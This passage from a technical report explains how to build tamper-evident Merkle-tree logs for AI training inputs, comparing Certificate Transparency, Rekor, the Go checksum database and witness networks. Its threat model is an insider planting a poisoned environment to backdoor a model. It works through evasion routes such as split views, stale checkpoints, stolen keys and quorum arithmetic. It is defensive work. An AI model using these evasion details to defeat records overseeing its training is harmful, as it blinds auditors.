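An auditor whose latest checkpoint covered five entries would get a valid consistency proof even if the administrator altered entry 5, because that checkpoint was signed before entry 5 existed. The administrator can therefore alter the entry without detection until somebody saves a checkpoint that covers it.

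A failed consistency check shows that something in the first six entries changed, but not what. If the auditor kept the leaf hashes, which total 256 bytes for the whole example run, comparing them with the current hashes shows that entry 5 changed. In a log with a million entries, an auditor with a copy of the tree can compare nodes from the top down and find a single altered entry after about 20 levels. The hashes can't restore the original entry, so someone must have kept a copy of it.

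Laurie and colleagues note that an auditor whose check fails generally has signed proof of the log's misbehaviour. Here, the proof would be both checkpoints and the eight current entries, which produce the new root but not the saved one. If an administrator refused to hand over the entries, the auditor could show only that the log had failed to supply a valid consistency proof, which would still be a good reason to investigate.

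A tree that stays on one machine gives no such protection. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that records AI agents' actions in such a tree on the user's own computer. It is meant to stop an agent from altering its own record. The design does not defend against anyone with full control of the machine, who could stop the program, edit the stored entries and rebuild the tree. Doing so would take secure hardware and copies of the roots held elsewhere, both of which Zhang leaves to future work.

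### Proof sizes and measured speeds

An inclusion proof needs at most log2(n) hashes, rounded up, for a log of n entries. A consistency proof needs at most one more. With 32-byte hashes, the maximum sizes of an inclusion proof are:

| Entries in the log | Hashes | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 448 |
| 1 million | 20 | 640 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 960 |

Zhang reports the same proof size, 448 bytes, for PunkGo at 10,000 entries. A developer could therefore log every file in every environment separately and still keep each proof under a kilobyte.

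Certificate Transparency uses essentially the same tree that Crosby and Wallach proposed in 2009 in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, where they called it a history tree. The two designs differ only in how they handle trees that aren't full. To test the history tree, Crosby and Wallach collected four million system messages from 13 servers in their department and replayed them 20 times, which gave a log of 80 million entries. Proving that a randomly chosen entry was in the log took 3,100 bytes on average. A hash chain would have needed an average of 40 million hashes, or 800 megabytes.

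Crosby and Wallach used SHA-1, whose hashes are 20 bytes long, so a path of 27 hashes alone would have taken 540 bytes. Their proofs were longer partly because each also included the path to the newest entry and partly because every hash came with 20 bytes of labels for searching the log.

The prototype added 1,750 entries per second on one core of a 2.4 GHz desktop processor. Signing a checkpoint after every entry used 83.3% of the processor time. Moving the signing elsewhere would have raised the rate to 10,500 entries per second, and Crosby and Wallach estimated about 17,000 if the log signed only one checkpoint for every 16 entries. Signing less often doesn't weaken the log, because an author whose entry shares a checkpoint with others can still ask for an inclusion proof. However, the author waits slightly longer for a signed checkpoint.

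The prototype produced 8,600 inclusion proofs per second for recent entries still in memory, but only 32 per second for entries anywhere in the log, because the disk had to find each piece of the proof. Modern solid-state drives should do far better. Still, an investigation of a model that finished training a year ago will need mostly old entries, so a developer should test proofs for old entries too.

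### Somebody has to check

Crosby and Wallach write that "tamper-evidence requires auditing". If a log's operator knows that nobody will ever check a certain checkpoint, the operator can change anything it covers. Crosby and Wallach therefore want every checkpoint to have some chance of an audit. They also want each person who adds an entry to pass the resulting checkpoint to auditors immediately, in case that person later helps the operator rewrite the log. At least one auditor has to be honest.

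Auditors don't have to check every day. An edit to entry 5 stays in the log, so the log will fail every later comparison with a checkpoint that covered the original entry. An auditor who checks on a random 5% of days has about a 95% chance of catching the edit within 60 days. This assumes the administrator shows everyone the same log, which takes outside witnesses to enforce.

It also assumes that the auditor keeps the old checkpoint until the next check. A badly written program might overwrite the old checkpoint with each new one without requesting a consistency proof. After the administrator's edit, the program would replace R6 with R8′ and destroy the only evidence. Once a consistency check succeeds, the auditor can safely delete the older checkpoint, because the newer one covers the same entries.

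Some programs skip the checks. In the mailing-list post *The names tiles Static CT API extension*, Valsorda (2025) described reviewing two new programs that read Certificate Transparency logs. Neither verified the signature on the log's root or checked that the downloaded entries were under that root. Both apparently read the logs only to get the website names in the certificates. Valsorda guessed that such programs account for a large part, perhaps most, of the logs' read traffic.

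People who collect website names from a log may come to little harm by skipping the checks, but they do nothing to expose a dishonest log. A training loader that skipped the checks would accept poisoned files with made-up proofs and still appear to work. The developer should test for this by changing one byte of a valid proof and confirming that the loader rejects the file.

### Tiles

In older designs, a reader asks the log server for a proof, and the server finds the right hashes and sends them. Newer designs keep the same hashing and proofs but store the tree as fixed files called tiles, each holding a block of neighbouring hashes. According to transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs*, readers work out which tiles they need, download them and build the proofs themselves.

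*tiles* (2026), a software package for such logs, stores up to 256 SHA-256 hashes in each tile, so a full tile takes up 8,192 bytes. The tile represents eight levels of the tree, but its file stores only the lowest level because a reader can compute the others. Each hash in a tile one step higher represents a full tile below it.

The example run needs one partly filled tile, which holds eight leaf hashes in 256 bytes. A reader can compute every node in the diagram and both proofs above from these hashes. In a log with a billion entries, an inclusion proof takes about four tiles, or up to 32 kilobytes, and sometimes a few more tiles for the newest part of the tree. The reader downloads roughly 30 times as much as with a ready-made proof, but can reuse the upper tiles to check many other entries.

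The software adds a hash to a tile only when that hash is permanent, and it never changes a stored tile, so any server can keep and distribute copies. Readers don't have to trust that server, because a false hash in a tile leads to the wrong root. Crosby and Wallach likewise pointed out that, for proofs in general, only the checkpoint needs a signature.

Tiles also reveal less about what an investigator is looking for. When an investigator requests a ready-made proof, the administrator can see which entry it is for if they are watching the log server. When the investigator requests a tile instead, the administrator can only narrow it down to 256 entries.

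### What the proofs assume about hashes

The proofs depend on collision resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. Insiders are well placed to exploit a hash function without this property. For example, someone who writes an environment could prepare a clean version and a poisoned version with the same hash, show the clean one to the reviewer, and later swap in the poisoned one without invalidating the entry, the tree or any proof.

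In 2017, researchers published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. No one has publicly done this with SHA-256, but training records may need to last for many years. Laurie and colleagues don't allow a log to change its hash function. If the function becomes unsafe, the operator has to freeze the log and start a new one. For a training log, the operator could make the old log's final root the first entry of the new one. The operator should also rehash the underlying files with the new function, preferably before anyone can produce collisions with the old one.

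### What a stolen signing key allows

Someone who steals the log's signing key can sign a checkpoint with any size and any root. The thief could then build a false log with a clean environment at entry 5 and give valid proofs to an investigator who has never seen a genuine checkpoint. The authors and reviewers sign their entries with their own keys, so this would work only if the thief also had those keys or the investigator didn't check the signatures.

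But the thief can't use the key to fool an auditor who already holds a genuine checkpoint. The consistency check fails as it did for the administrator, because it depends on the hashes and not on who signed the root. The key alone also doesn't let the thief change the entries on the real log server.

Theft of the signing key makes its signatures weaker evidence. Two conflicting checkpoints show that somebody used the key, but a developer caught rewriting the log could blame a thief. A thief can also backdate checkpoints, because the signer chooses the date. Once the developer discovers the theft, others can rely on a checkpoint signed with that key only if an outside party received it before the theft.

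Operators often protect the signing key with a hardware security module, a device that signs data without revealing the key. This makes the key hard to copy, but an administrator who is allowed to use the device can still sign a false checkpoint with it.

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out the private keys behind today's common signatures, which would have the same effect as stealing them. Signatures designed to resist this are much larger. The IETF draft standard *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) compares 64 bytes for a current signature with 2,420 bytes for ML-DSA-44, one of the replacements. The difference hardly matters for a checkpoint, because one signature covers the whole log. But each entry with two signers in the example run would need 4,840 bytes of signatures instead of 128, or about 4.8 gigabytes for a million such entries.

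## How Certificate Transparency and Rekor work, and which design to copy

A developer can base a training log on an existing design. Certificate Transparency logs website certificates, Rekor logs software signatures, and the Go checksum database logs the contents of software packages. All three use the same kind of Merkle tree, but they differ in who writes the entries, who reads them and what happens to an item that nobody logged.

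### Certificate Transparency

A website's certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to that website. Organisations called certificate authorities issue certificates, and a browser accepts a certificate for any website from any authority on its list. An attacker who breaks into one of these authorities can therefore forge a certificate for any website. In 2011, attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar, forged a certificate for Google's domains and used it to impersonate Gmail to users in Iran. Google caught the forgery through certificate pinning, which ties a site to particular keys but doesn't scale well to the whole web.

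A team at Google then developed Certificate Transparency, which makes authorities disclose the certificates they issue. The original version works as follows:

1. The authority sends a draft of the certificate to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay, usually 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the SCTs into the finished certificate and gives it to the website.
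4. When someone visits the website, the browser checks the SCTs and refuses the certificate if there are too few.
5. Each log adds the certificate to its tree and signs a new checkpoint.
6. Monitors read the new entries, and the owner of a domain looks for certificates that the owner never requested.

The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires SCTs from two logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and from three logs for one valid for longer. At least two of the SCTs must come from different operators, so a dishonest operator can't satisfy the rule alone.

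The logs don't check whether a domain's owner requested a certificate, so a forged certificate for a bank gets its SCTs like any other. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) points out that the system lets the domain's owner detect false certificates but doesn't prevent them. Detection works because browsers reject unlogged certificates, so a forger can't use a forged certificate without making it visible to the bank. The bank knows which certificates it requested and has a strong reason to look for others.

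In a training log, the loader takes the browser's place by refusing unlogged files. No one reliably fills the role of the domain owner, or of the address owner in Valsorda's keyserver, so the developer has to assign someone to read the entries.

The loader should be stricter than the browser about outdated log lists. Chrome stops enforcing its rule if its list of approved logs is more than 70 days old, since an outdated browser would otherwise reject good certificates from new logs. If a training loader did the same, an insider could disable the check by blocking its updates for long enough. A loader with an outdated list should stop and alert an operator.

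### From promises to immediate entries

The merge delay let authorities issue certificates without waiting for a log to update its tree, but several important logs have exceeded the delay, according to *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025). A log can fall behind because it accepts certificates faster than it can add them, or because it goes down, as Cloudflare's did in November 2023 when its data centre lost power. Browsers may then stop trusting the log, which disrupts everyone who depends on it.

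A promise to add entries within 24 hours would be of little use for training. If the log accepted entry 5 at 10:20 on 3 March, it would have until 10:20 the next morning to add it, almost eight hours after the run ended. An administrator could therefore hold the entry back for the entire run. Only the employee who planted the poison would have the signed promise, and that employee would have no reason to report the delay.

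In 2023, Valsorda proposed a replacement, now called the Static CT API. The log holds each submission briefly, adds it to the tree in a batch, and only then returns the SCT. Sunlight, Valsorda's implementation, creates a batch every second by default. Cloudflare's implementation typically answers within one or two seconds. McPherrin describes the effective merge delay as zero in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight*. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* limits the merge delay these logs may state to one minute.

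The new SCT also includes the entry's number, so a checker can download the right tile without searching the log for the certificate. But browsers still normally rely on the SCT's signature and don't check an inclusion proof on each visit. A dishonest log operator could sign an SCT and never add the certificate. A training loader handles far fewer items than a browser, so it can require an inclusion proof for every item.

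The web has largely switched to the newer design. In 2025, Chrome began to accept SCTs from the new logs, but *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* still required at least one from an older log in case the untested software failed. By November, DeBlasio (2025) was proposing in *Discussion* to drop that condition, and Chrome's policy no longer contains it. In December, Let's Encrypt, which issues most of the web's publicly trusted certificates, began closing its older logs to new entries (McPherrin, 2025, *Let's Encrypt Oak Logs going Read-Only*). A developer starting today should therefore copy the newer design.

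Sunlight's way of saving data is also worth copying. It writes the new tiles, then saves the checkpoint, and only then responds to the waiting submitters. It keeps the latest checkpoint in a separate store that always returns the newest value. Without such a store, a backup server started by mistake could add different entries and sign a second tree of the same size, and an auditor could not tell this accident from dishonesty by the log's operator.

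Hardware faults can look like tampering too. Cloudflare reports that a single flipped bit has caused logs to produce wrong results and lose their approval. A developer should keep backups of the tree and the entries so an investigator can tell a damaged disk from an edited record.

### What Rekor records

Rekor is the log of Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. Sigstore's *Rekor Overview* describes Rekor as both a public service that anyone can use and software that a company can run privately.

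Meiklejohn and colleagues describe the usual way to sign a file. The signer creates a temporary key pair and logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, then issues a certificate, typically valid for ten minutes, that ties the public key to the signer's identity. The signer signs the file's hash and sends the hash, signature and certificate to Rekor, which adds them to the log and returns an inclusion proof. The signer saves all of this in a small file called a bundle and no longer needs the private key.

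Someone who receives the file and its bundle makes five checks:

- The file's hash matches the signed hash.
- The signature matches the public key in the certificate.
- The certificate comes from Fulcio and names the expected signer.
- The inclusion proof leads to a root that Rekor signed.
- A trusted timestamp shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid.

Verifiers can do this offline. In tests by Meiklejohn and colleagues, verification took about 6 milliseconds on top of hashing the file, while signing took about half a second, mostly because of the call to Rekor.

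The name in the certificate matters because anyone can add entries to the public log. An employee could sign a poisoned environment with a personal Google account and get a valid bundle. A loader that accepted any valid bundle would accept this one, so the loader needs to check the name against a list of identities allowed to register training material.

Rekor has no equivalent of the browser, so each software project decides whether to require an entry, and signers have to watch the log for misuse of their own identities. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* shows how hard that can be. The team behind the company's AICR software wanted to find any release signature it hadn't made itself, which would point to a stolen key or login. The original Rekor couldn't search for the type of identity the team used, so the team had to read the whole public log. The log grew about 50 times faster than the team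 could scan it.

### Rekor version 2

Version 2 became generally available on 10 October 2025. It stores the log as tiles, which readers can download in bulk, and NVIDIA found that this made scanning about a hundred times faster. One worker could now keep up. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* describes several other changes that affect anyone using it for training records:

| Change | Consequence for a training log |
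|---|---|
| Rekor adds entries in batches, so a reply takes a few seconds | A short wait before a run; signers can submit many files in parallel |
| Two entry types remain out of eleven, one for files and one for signed statements about files | The fields of entry 5 go into a separate file, and the log holds its hash |
| A new log, or shard, opens each year at a new address, and the old one freezes | The loader needs the keys of old shards, and a run over New Year may use two |
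| Rekor no longer stores signed statements | The developer must keep the provenance records |
| Rekor no longer has a search index | The developer must keep each entry's number and proof |

Version 2 also leaves trusted timestamps to a separate service.

A signed statement about a training run may contain confidential details, and older client software sends the whole statement to Rekor for processing. According to a 2026 post by Sigstore, the log can now work from a hash, but some clients may not have released the change yet. A developer who uses the public service should confirm what its client sends.

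The yearly change of address can also go wrong. NVIDIA warns that a client with out-of-date saved settings may fall back to version 1 and log only a warning. A monitor that reads only version 2 would then miss the entry.

Sigstore originally planned to make version 2 the default for the public service, but it announced in the same 2026 post that version 1 would remain the default "for the foreseeable future". Moving to version 2 would break some client software, and the later move to quantum-resistant signatures will break clients again, so Sigstore may prefer to disrupt its users only once. Version 2 runs in production, but signers have to opt in, as AICR did. A company setting up a private log has no existing clients to break, so it can start with version 2.

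Frozen shards may not stay online indefinitely. In June 2026, the certificate authority DigiCert was about to shut down some old Certificate Transparency logs. It agreed to keep one set online longer after a complaint that nobody could download the logs in time (Roos, 2026). A backdoor may be discovered years after training, so a developer should keep its own copy of every shard it has used.

### The Go checksum database

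Packages for the Go programming language come from public code repositories. The owner of a repository can change a version after publishing it, so two programmers who download "version 1.4" may get different code. Google runs the Go checksum database to expose such changes.

When a programmer's computer downloads a package version for the first time, the go command requests its hash from the database. If nobody has requested it before, the database downloads the package itself, computes the hash and adds it to the log. Everyone who requests it later gets the same hash, and the go command rejects code that doesn't match. The package's author doesn't submit or sign anything, so the entry records only the hash of what the operator first downloaded.

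The Go checksum database has no SCTs, and the go command checks the inclusion proof directly. The command also remembers the latest checkpoint and checks that the next one is consistent with it. McPherrin notes that parts of the Static CT API come directly from this database.

In Certificate Transparency, log operators are accountable for statements that certificate authorities make. In the Go database, as in Valsorda's keyserver, the operator logs its own statements and can't later deny them. A training log is closer to the Go database, because one company writes the entries, runs the log and operates the loaders. It doesn't need several logs and a system of promises, which serve many competing authorities and browsers that can't consult a log on every visit. Like the go command, the loader can require a proof and store the last checkpoint.

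The log server can also compute the hashes itself, as the database does. It would fetch environment B from storage and hash the files, so the author couldn't register a hash for files that nobody had saved.

But programmers all over the world hold the Go database's checkpoints, and anyone can download a public package and recompute its hash. A training log lacks this protection because its loaders all belong to the developer. An administrator who rewrites entry 5 may therefore also be able to reset the loaders' checkpoints, so the developer should copy Certificate Transparency by involving outsiders who can hold the operator to account.

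Training looks more like Certificate Transparency when outside vendors supply the environments. A vendor knows what it delivered and doesn't want to be blamed for poisoning by someone else, much as a domain owner doesn't want a false certificate. The developer could send each vendor the entry, its salt and an inclusion proof, and the vendor could check that the hash matches the files it delivered. This would catch an employee who altered an environment after delivery, but not a vendor that poisoned it.

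### Signing the finished model

Model signing applies the same tools to a model's weights. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and its partners released version 1.0 of their model-signing software in April 2025. The software hashes each file, puts the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. It can also split large files and hash the pieces in parallel. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues signed a 14-gigabyte model in 1.4 seconds. Llama 3.1 405B, whose repository takes up about 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes, almost all of it spent hashing.

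The signature protects users from a download site that swaps in another model, but a poisoned model gets a signature as valid as a clean model's. Meiklejohn and colleagues say that signing alone gives users no information about how a model was produced.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes an integrity claim, that a model has a certain hash, from a provenance claim, that a certain process produced the model from certain inputs. Anyone with the files can check the hash, but the user has to trust the signer about the process.

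Model signing is still useful to an investigator because it links a model in use to the training log. The hashes of the released files should match those in entry 7, which leads to the approved inputs in entry 6 and then to environment B. CoSAI recommends signing at the end of training as well as at publication, since an insider could alter the model in between. If the developer compresses the weights or trains them further before release, the hashes change, so each step needs its own entry naming the old and new files.

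### Which log to choose

A developer can realistically put hashes in a public log, run a private log, or run a private log and publish its checkpoints. The last option is best for most developers because it exposes a rewrite by any of the three insiders without making the entries public.

| Design | What outsiders learn | Employee | Administrator | Developer as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public log holding only hashes | Time and number of entries, and usually who signed them | Resists | Resists | Resists, if the log's operator is honest |
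| Private Rekor or Tessera log | Nothing | Resists | Does not resist | Does not resist |
| Private log with published checkpoints | The log's size at each publication | Resists | Resists for entries already covered | Resists for entries already covered, if outsiders keep the checkpoints |

"Resists" here means only that changing an existing entry leaves evidence.

A public log reveals a lot even when salted hashes hide the files. The certificate in a Rekor entry can contain the signer's email address, so a competitor could count how many environments a developer registers each week, and an intelligence service could collect the names of the people who build them. Sigstore provides a copy of the public log that anyone can search with database queries. The developer can hide individual names by signing everything with one company key, but that key identifies every entry as the company's. Website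 owners face a similar problem. DigiCert advises customers who want to keep certificates out of public logs to use a private certificate authority, which browsers don't trust by default.

A public log also mixes the developer's entries with everyone else's. The developer could register the poisoned environment B under one identity and a clean version under another. Both entries would be genuine, and the developer could later show an investigator only the clean one. If the log held only the developer's entries, the investigator could go through them by number and ask for an explanation of each.

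The public Rekor service aims for 99.5% availability, which allows about 44 hours of downtime a year. Existing bundles would still work during an outage, but nobody could register new files, and runs that needed those files would have to wait.

For a private log, Rekor suits a developer who already signs files with Sigstore. A developer who wants to store entries in a custom format, such as the fields of entry 5, would do better with Tessera, the library that Rekor version 2 is built on. Tessera can store its data on Google Cloud, Amazon's cloud, a MySQL database or an ordinary file system.

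Either way, every loader needs a trustworthy copy of the log's public key. When setting up a private Sigstore, Petrov (2026) found it inconvenient to distribute the necessary files by hand and turned to TUF, a system for delivering signed updates. The distribution method also affects security, because an administrator who can replace the key file on a loader can direct the loader to a different log, and every proof from that log will pass. Changes to the key file should need approval from someone who doesn't administer the log.

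Publishing checkpoints adds little work, because each one contains only the log's name, size, root and signature. But outsiders can subtract one size from the next to see how many entries the developer added. Publishing on a fixed schedule hides exactly when entries were added, and dummy entries can hide how many were real, although an auditor would then have to confirm that the dummies are empty.

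The schedule also determines how long after an entry arrives an administrator can rewrite it unnoticed. If the developer publishes a checkpoint every five minutes, the one at 11:05 covers the approval that arrived at 11:00, and the loader can wait for that checkpoint before starting the job.

The developer can sign each checkpoint and register its hash in the public Rekor log under a single company identity. This is better than posting checkpoints on its own website, where it could later replace them. Registration puts a record of the checkpoint outside the company's control and reveals only that the company runs a log on a regular schedule. However, Rekor doesn't check whether one checkpoint is consistent with the next, so the developer could register checkpoints from two different histories and give one set to its auditor and the other to a regulator.

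## Using outside witnesses so that everyone sees the same log

Publishing checkpoints exposes a rewrite only if everyone who keeps them is following the same log. An administrator who plans ahead never has to rewrite anything. At 10:20 on 3 March, when entry 5 arrives, the administrator can start a second tree and keep both growing:

| | Tree for the training team | Tree for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
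| Entries 0 to 4 | Identical | Identical |
| Entry 5 | Environment B, poisoned | Environment B, clean |
| Root for six entries | R6 | R6′ |
| Root for eight entries | R8 | R8′ |

The administrator signs both trees with the log's key. The loader requests proof that the poisoned environment is in the log, gets a valid proof from the first tree, and loads the files. The auditor sees only the second tree. The auditor saves R6′ on 3 March and gets a valid consistency proof from R6′ to R8′ the next morning. Entry 5 also matches the clean files the administrator hands over.

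This is called a split view, and Valsorda writes that a log with no defence against split views is "just a complicated signature algorithm". The proofs can't reveal a split view, because each reader compares new checkpoints only with those they have already seen. The specification *tlog checkpoint* forbids a log from signing two checkpoints that no consistency proof can connect, but someone who holds the key can still do it.

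An honest log never signs two different roots for the same size, so the loader and the auditor could prove the fraud by comparing their checkpoints for six entries, without looking at any of the entries. The difficulty is getting both checkpoints to someone who can compare them.

### What a witness does

A witness is an outside service that remembers the last checkpoint it signed for each log and signs a new one only if it is consistent with that. The exchange goes like this:

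1. The log signs a new checkpoint and sends it to the witness, with a consistency proof and the size of the older checkpoint where the proof starts.
2. The witness compares that size with the last checkpoint it signed for this log. If they differ, it refuses and replies with the size it holds, as the specification *tlog witness* requires.
3. The witness checks the log's signature, and checks the proof against the root it stored.
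4. If everything matches, the witness stores the new checkpoint in place of the old one and returns a dated signature.
5. The log attaches this signature to the checkpoint, and loaders and auditors check it along with the log's own.

Suppose the witness last signed the checkpoint for five entries, and the administrator tries to get both trees signed:

| Request | Response |
|---|---|
| R6, with a proof from five entries | Signs, and stores R6 |
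| R6′, with a proof from five entries | Refuses, and replies that it already holds six |
| R6′, as a repeat of the checkpoint for six entries | Refuses, because the root differs from R6 |
| R8′, with a proof from six entries | Refuses, because no proof connects R6 to R8′ |
| R8, with a proof from six entries | Signs, and stores R8 |

The witness must store the new checkpoint before it releases the signature, and must handle one request at a time for each log. Otherwise the administrator could send R6 and R6′ at the same moment and get both signed against the checkpoint for five entries.

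The witness cannot determine which tree is clean, so it signs whichever arrives first. If it signs the clean tree, the loader never gets a witnessed checkpoint that includes the poisoned files. If it signs the poisoned tree, the auditor never gets a witnessed checkpoint for the clean one. The loader and the auditor must both require the witness's signature, because a loader that checks only the log's signature will still load the poisoned files.

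A witness needs very little data. The sample checkpoint in the specification *tlog cosignature* covers 20,852,163 entries in five lines of text: the log's name, the size, the root, the log's signature and a witness's signature. The witness keeps only the latest checkpoint and never reads the entries. Some proofs contain leaf hashes (the proof that a log grew from five to six entries includes L4 and L5), but these reveal nothing useful about entries whose sensitive fields are salted or keyed hashes. A developer can therefore use a witness without disclosing its training data, although the witness learns the log's size and when it grows.

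It also means the witness can't judge the entries. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of a firmware log, where a witness couldn't tell whether the firmware was legitimate. A witness would sign a log containing the poisoned environment as readily as any other, so somebody else has to read the entries. But a witness that ignores the entries can serve many unrelated logs at once. Meunier's *A witness ecosystem* contrasts this with auditors, who have to understand one log's particular structure.

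Witnessing adds little delay. The Tessera software contacts all the witnesses in parallel and publishes the checkpoint once enough have signed. In Valsorda's keyserver, this takes less than a second.

### Gossip, the older proposal

Before witnesses, the usual proposal was gossip, in which the readers of a log exchange the checkpoints they have seen. The 2013 standard for Certificate Transparency called for all clients to do this but left the method to a later document. *Auditing Key Transparency* (Galicer, Meunier and Lewi) calls gossip the active approach, because users have to report what they saw, and calls a third party's signature the passive approach.

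Gossip works poorly for a training log. The loaders sit inside a network that the administrator may control, so the administrator could block or alter their messages. Gossip also detects a split view only after it has happened, and by then the job may have trained on the poisoned files. With witnesses, the loader doesn't accept the files until a witness's signature exists.

Comparing checkpoints directly is worthwhile for outsiders because it takes little effort. If an auditor and a regulator email each other their latest checkpoints once a week and request a consistency proof between the two from the log, they will discover if the developer is showing them different histories. This works even if every witness is dishonest, but it won't reveal whether the data loaders received a different history.

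A log that uses witnesses depends on them being online. Galicer and colleagues describe how Cloudflare checks and signs WhatsApp's log of its users' encryption keys, which WhatsApp aims to publish every 30 seconds. When publication failed during one incident, the backlog made the proofs six times as large, which was more than Cloudflare had planned for. A witness for a training log would have less trouble catching up, because a consistency proof barely grows with the number of new entries. But a loader that needs a witness's signature to continue will be stuck until the witness is back online.

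### How many signatures to require

The developer can prepare for outages by choosing several witnesses and requiring signatures from only some of them. If there are n witnesses, the loader accepts a checkpoint signed by k of them, and monitors (the people or programs that read the entries) require signatures from m.

Suppose d of the witnesses are dishonest and will sign anything. A split view needs k signatures on the loader's tree and m on the monitors' tree. An honest witness signs only one of the two trees, so the honest witnesses supply at most n − d signatures between them. The dishonest ones can sign both, which gives at most 2d more. So a split view requires:

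k + m ≤ (n − d) + 2d

d ≥ k + m − n

If k + m − n is zero or less, the administrator doesn't need any dishonest witnesses and can send one tree to some witnesses and the other to the rest.

With three witnesses and a requirement of two signatures for everyone, any two sets of signatures share at least 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 witness, so one dishonest witness is enough to let the administrator show people different logs. If witnesses A and B are honest but C is not, the administrator can send the poisoned tree to A and the clean one to B, and C can sign both. The loader then accepts the poisoned tree because A and C signed it, and the auditor accepts the clean one because B and C signed it.

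| Witnesses (n) | Loader requires (k) | Monitors require (m) | Dishonest witnesses needed | Outages the loader survives | Outages monitors survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Requiring two of three witnesses is therefore no safer against dishonesty than relying on a single witness, and arguably a little worse, since the administrator can pick the most corruptible of the three. It does let the developer continue the run when one witness goes offline.

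The case of three signatures out of ten for clients comes from Valsorda, who suggests it for services with very strict uptime requirements, provided that monitors periodically receive signatures from at least eight of the ten. By the formula, eight is the minimum because seven would allow a split view with no dishonest witness. Clients need fewer signatures because a loader holding up a training job can't wait as long as a monitor can. The log can publish with three signatures and collect the other five over the rest of the day. Even with eight, a single dishonest witness is enough for a split view, so a developer that can tolerate more waiting should require more signatures.

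Valsorda's example also lets each operator sign with any one of several machines. If those machines don't share their stored checkpoints, the administrator could show one tree to one machine and the other tree to another. The operator would then have signed both trees, even though each machine behaved correctly. A developer that accepts such an arrangement should ask whether the machines use a common database. Google's staging witness, for example, has servers in several regions but keeps its data in a single regional database.

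### Why the developer's own witness must not count

Valsorda required signatures from two of three witnesses for the demonstration keyserver. The witnesses were run by Google's TrustFabric team, the VPN company Mullvad, and Geomys. Geomys is Valsorda's own organisation and also operates the keyserver.

By the formula, a split view requires one dishonest witness, and the log's operator, Geomys, controls one of the witnesses. Geomys could send one tree to Google and the other to Mullvad, sign both itself, and satisfy the rule on each side without outside help. The choice does little harm here because this is a demonstration using test services, and anyone running the client can substitute a different policy. If a developer copied this policy for training records, the log would have no protection against the third insider, the developer acting as a whole.

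If the developer runs w of the n witnesses, the number of outside witnesses it would have to corrupt is:

k + m − n − w

For the keyserver this is 2 + 2 − 3 − 1 = 0. Replacing the developer's witness with a third outside one raises it to 1, and using only two outside witnesses and requiring both signatures raises it to 2. An individual draft submitted to the IETF (2026) defines a witness as a party other than the log's operator. A developer may still want an internal witness, run by a different team, to detect an administrator acting alone, but its signature shouldn't count towards the number that loaders and auditors require.

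The number of witnesses should be the number of independent organisations that sign, because one organisation may control many devices. According to Transparency.dev, custodians around the world hold 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small computers built only for witnessing. But Google's TrustFabric team operates that network, and Transparency.dev counts it as one "reputational unit", so the 15 devices should count as one witness in the formula.

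### Old checkpoints that are still valid

Witnesses also need to stop an administrator from hiding recent entries behind an old checkpoint. Suppose the witnesses have signed everything up to entry 7, and on 4 March the auditor asks for the latest checkpoint. The administrator sends one from the previous morning, which covers only entries 0 to 4. This checkpoint is genuine, enough witnesses signed it, and it is consistent with everything the auditor has seen, so the auditor can't tell that the log has grown since then or that entry 5 exists.

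Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021), a design note from an open-source log project, describes this attack and a slower version in which the monitor does get new checkpoints, but always late. The note points out that nobody can prove afterwards that the log or the witnesses did anything wrong, because every signature is correct. Requiring more signatures doesn't help, because there is only one tree.

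Dated signatures limit how long an old checkpoint can pass as the latest one. In the current format, each witness includes the time in its signature, and it may sign a checkpoint again only if that is still the latest one it has seen. For example, once an honest witness has signed a checkpoint for six entries, it won't sign the one for five again with a new date. The auditor sets a maximum age for signatures and rejects older ones. The log therefore has to keep getting new signatures even when nothing has changed, as Valsorda's keyserver does once a day.

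The maximum age determines how long entry 5 can stay hidden. With a limit of 24 hours, the administrator can keep showing the checkpoint for five entries until about 10:20 on 4 March, long after the run has ended. With a limit of one hour, this stops working by 11:20 on 3 March, 15 minutes after training starts. The quorum rule still applies, so the auditor needs m signatures that are all within the age limit.

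This check is easy to forget. Valsorda's original keyserver code left it out of the monitoring mode, and a later correction added it in 15 lines.

A checkpoint that is too old may mean only that the log or a witness is down, so the auditor could contact a witness directly to find out. Under the *tlog witness* rules, a witness that receives a request with the wrong starting size replies with the size it last signed. An auditor who submits the old checkpoint with a starting size of zero should therefore learn that the witness has already signed for eight entries.

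### The Witness Network in 2026

The Witness Network keeps public lists of logs that need witnesses, and participating witnesses load these lists automatically. To join, Valsorda submitted the keyserver's public key, a contact address and a limit of 1,440 requests a day. A training log that published a checkpoint every five minutes would need 288 a day. Listing a log publicly also reveals that it exists.

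Valsorda's log was soon set up in "a handful of witnesses". Google, Geomys and IPng Networks, which also runs Certificate Transparency logs, describe five between them:

| Operator | Witness | Status | What the operator promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Little Garden | Development | Nothing; it may disappear or lose its data without notice |
| Google | Ring any bells? | Staging | Best effort; no resets or key changes without good reason |
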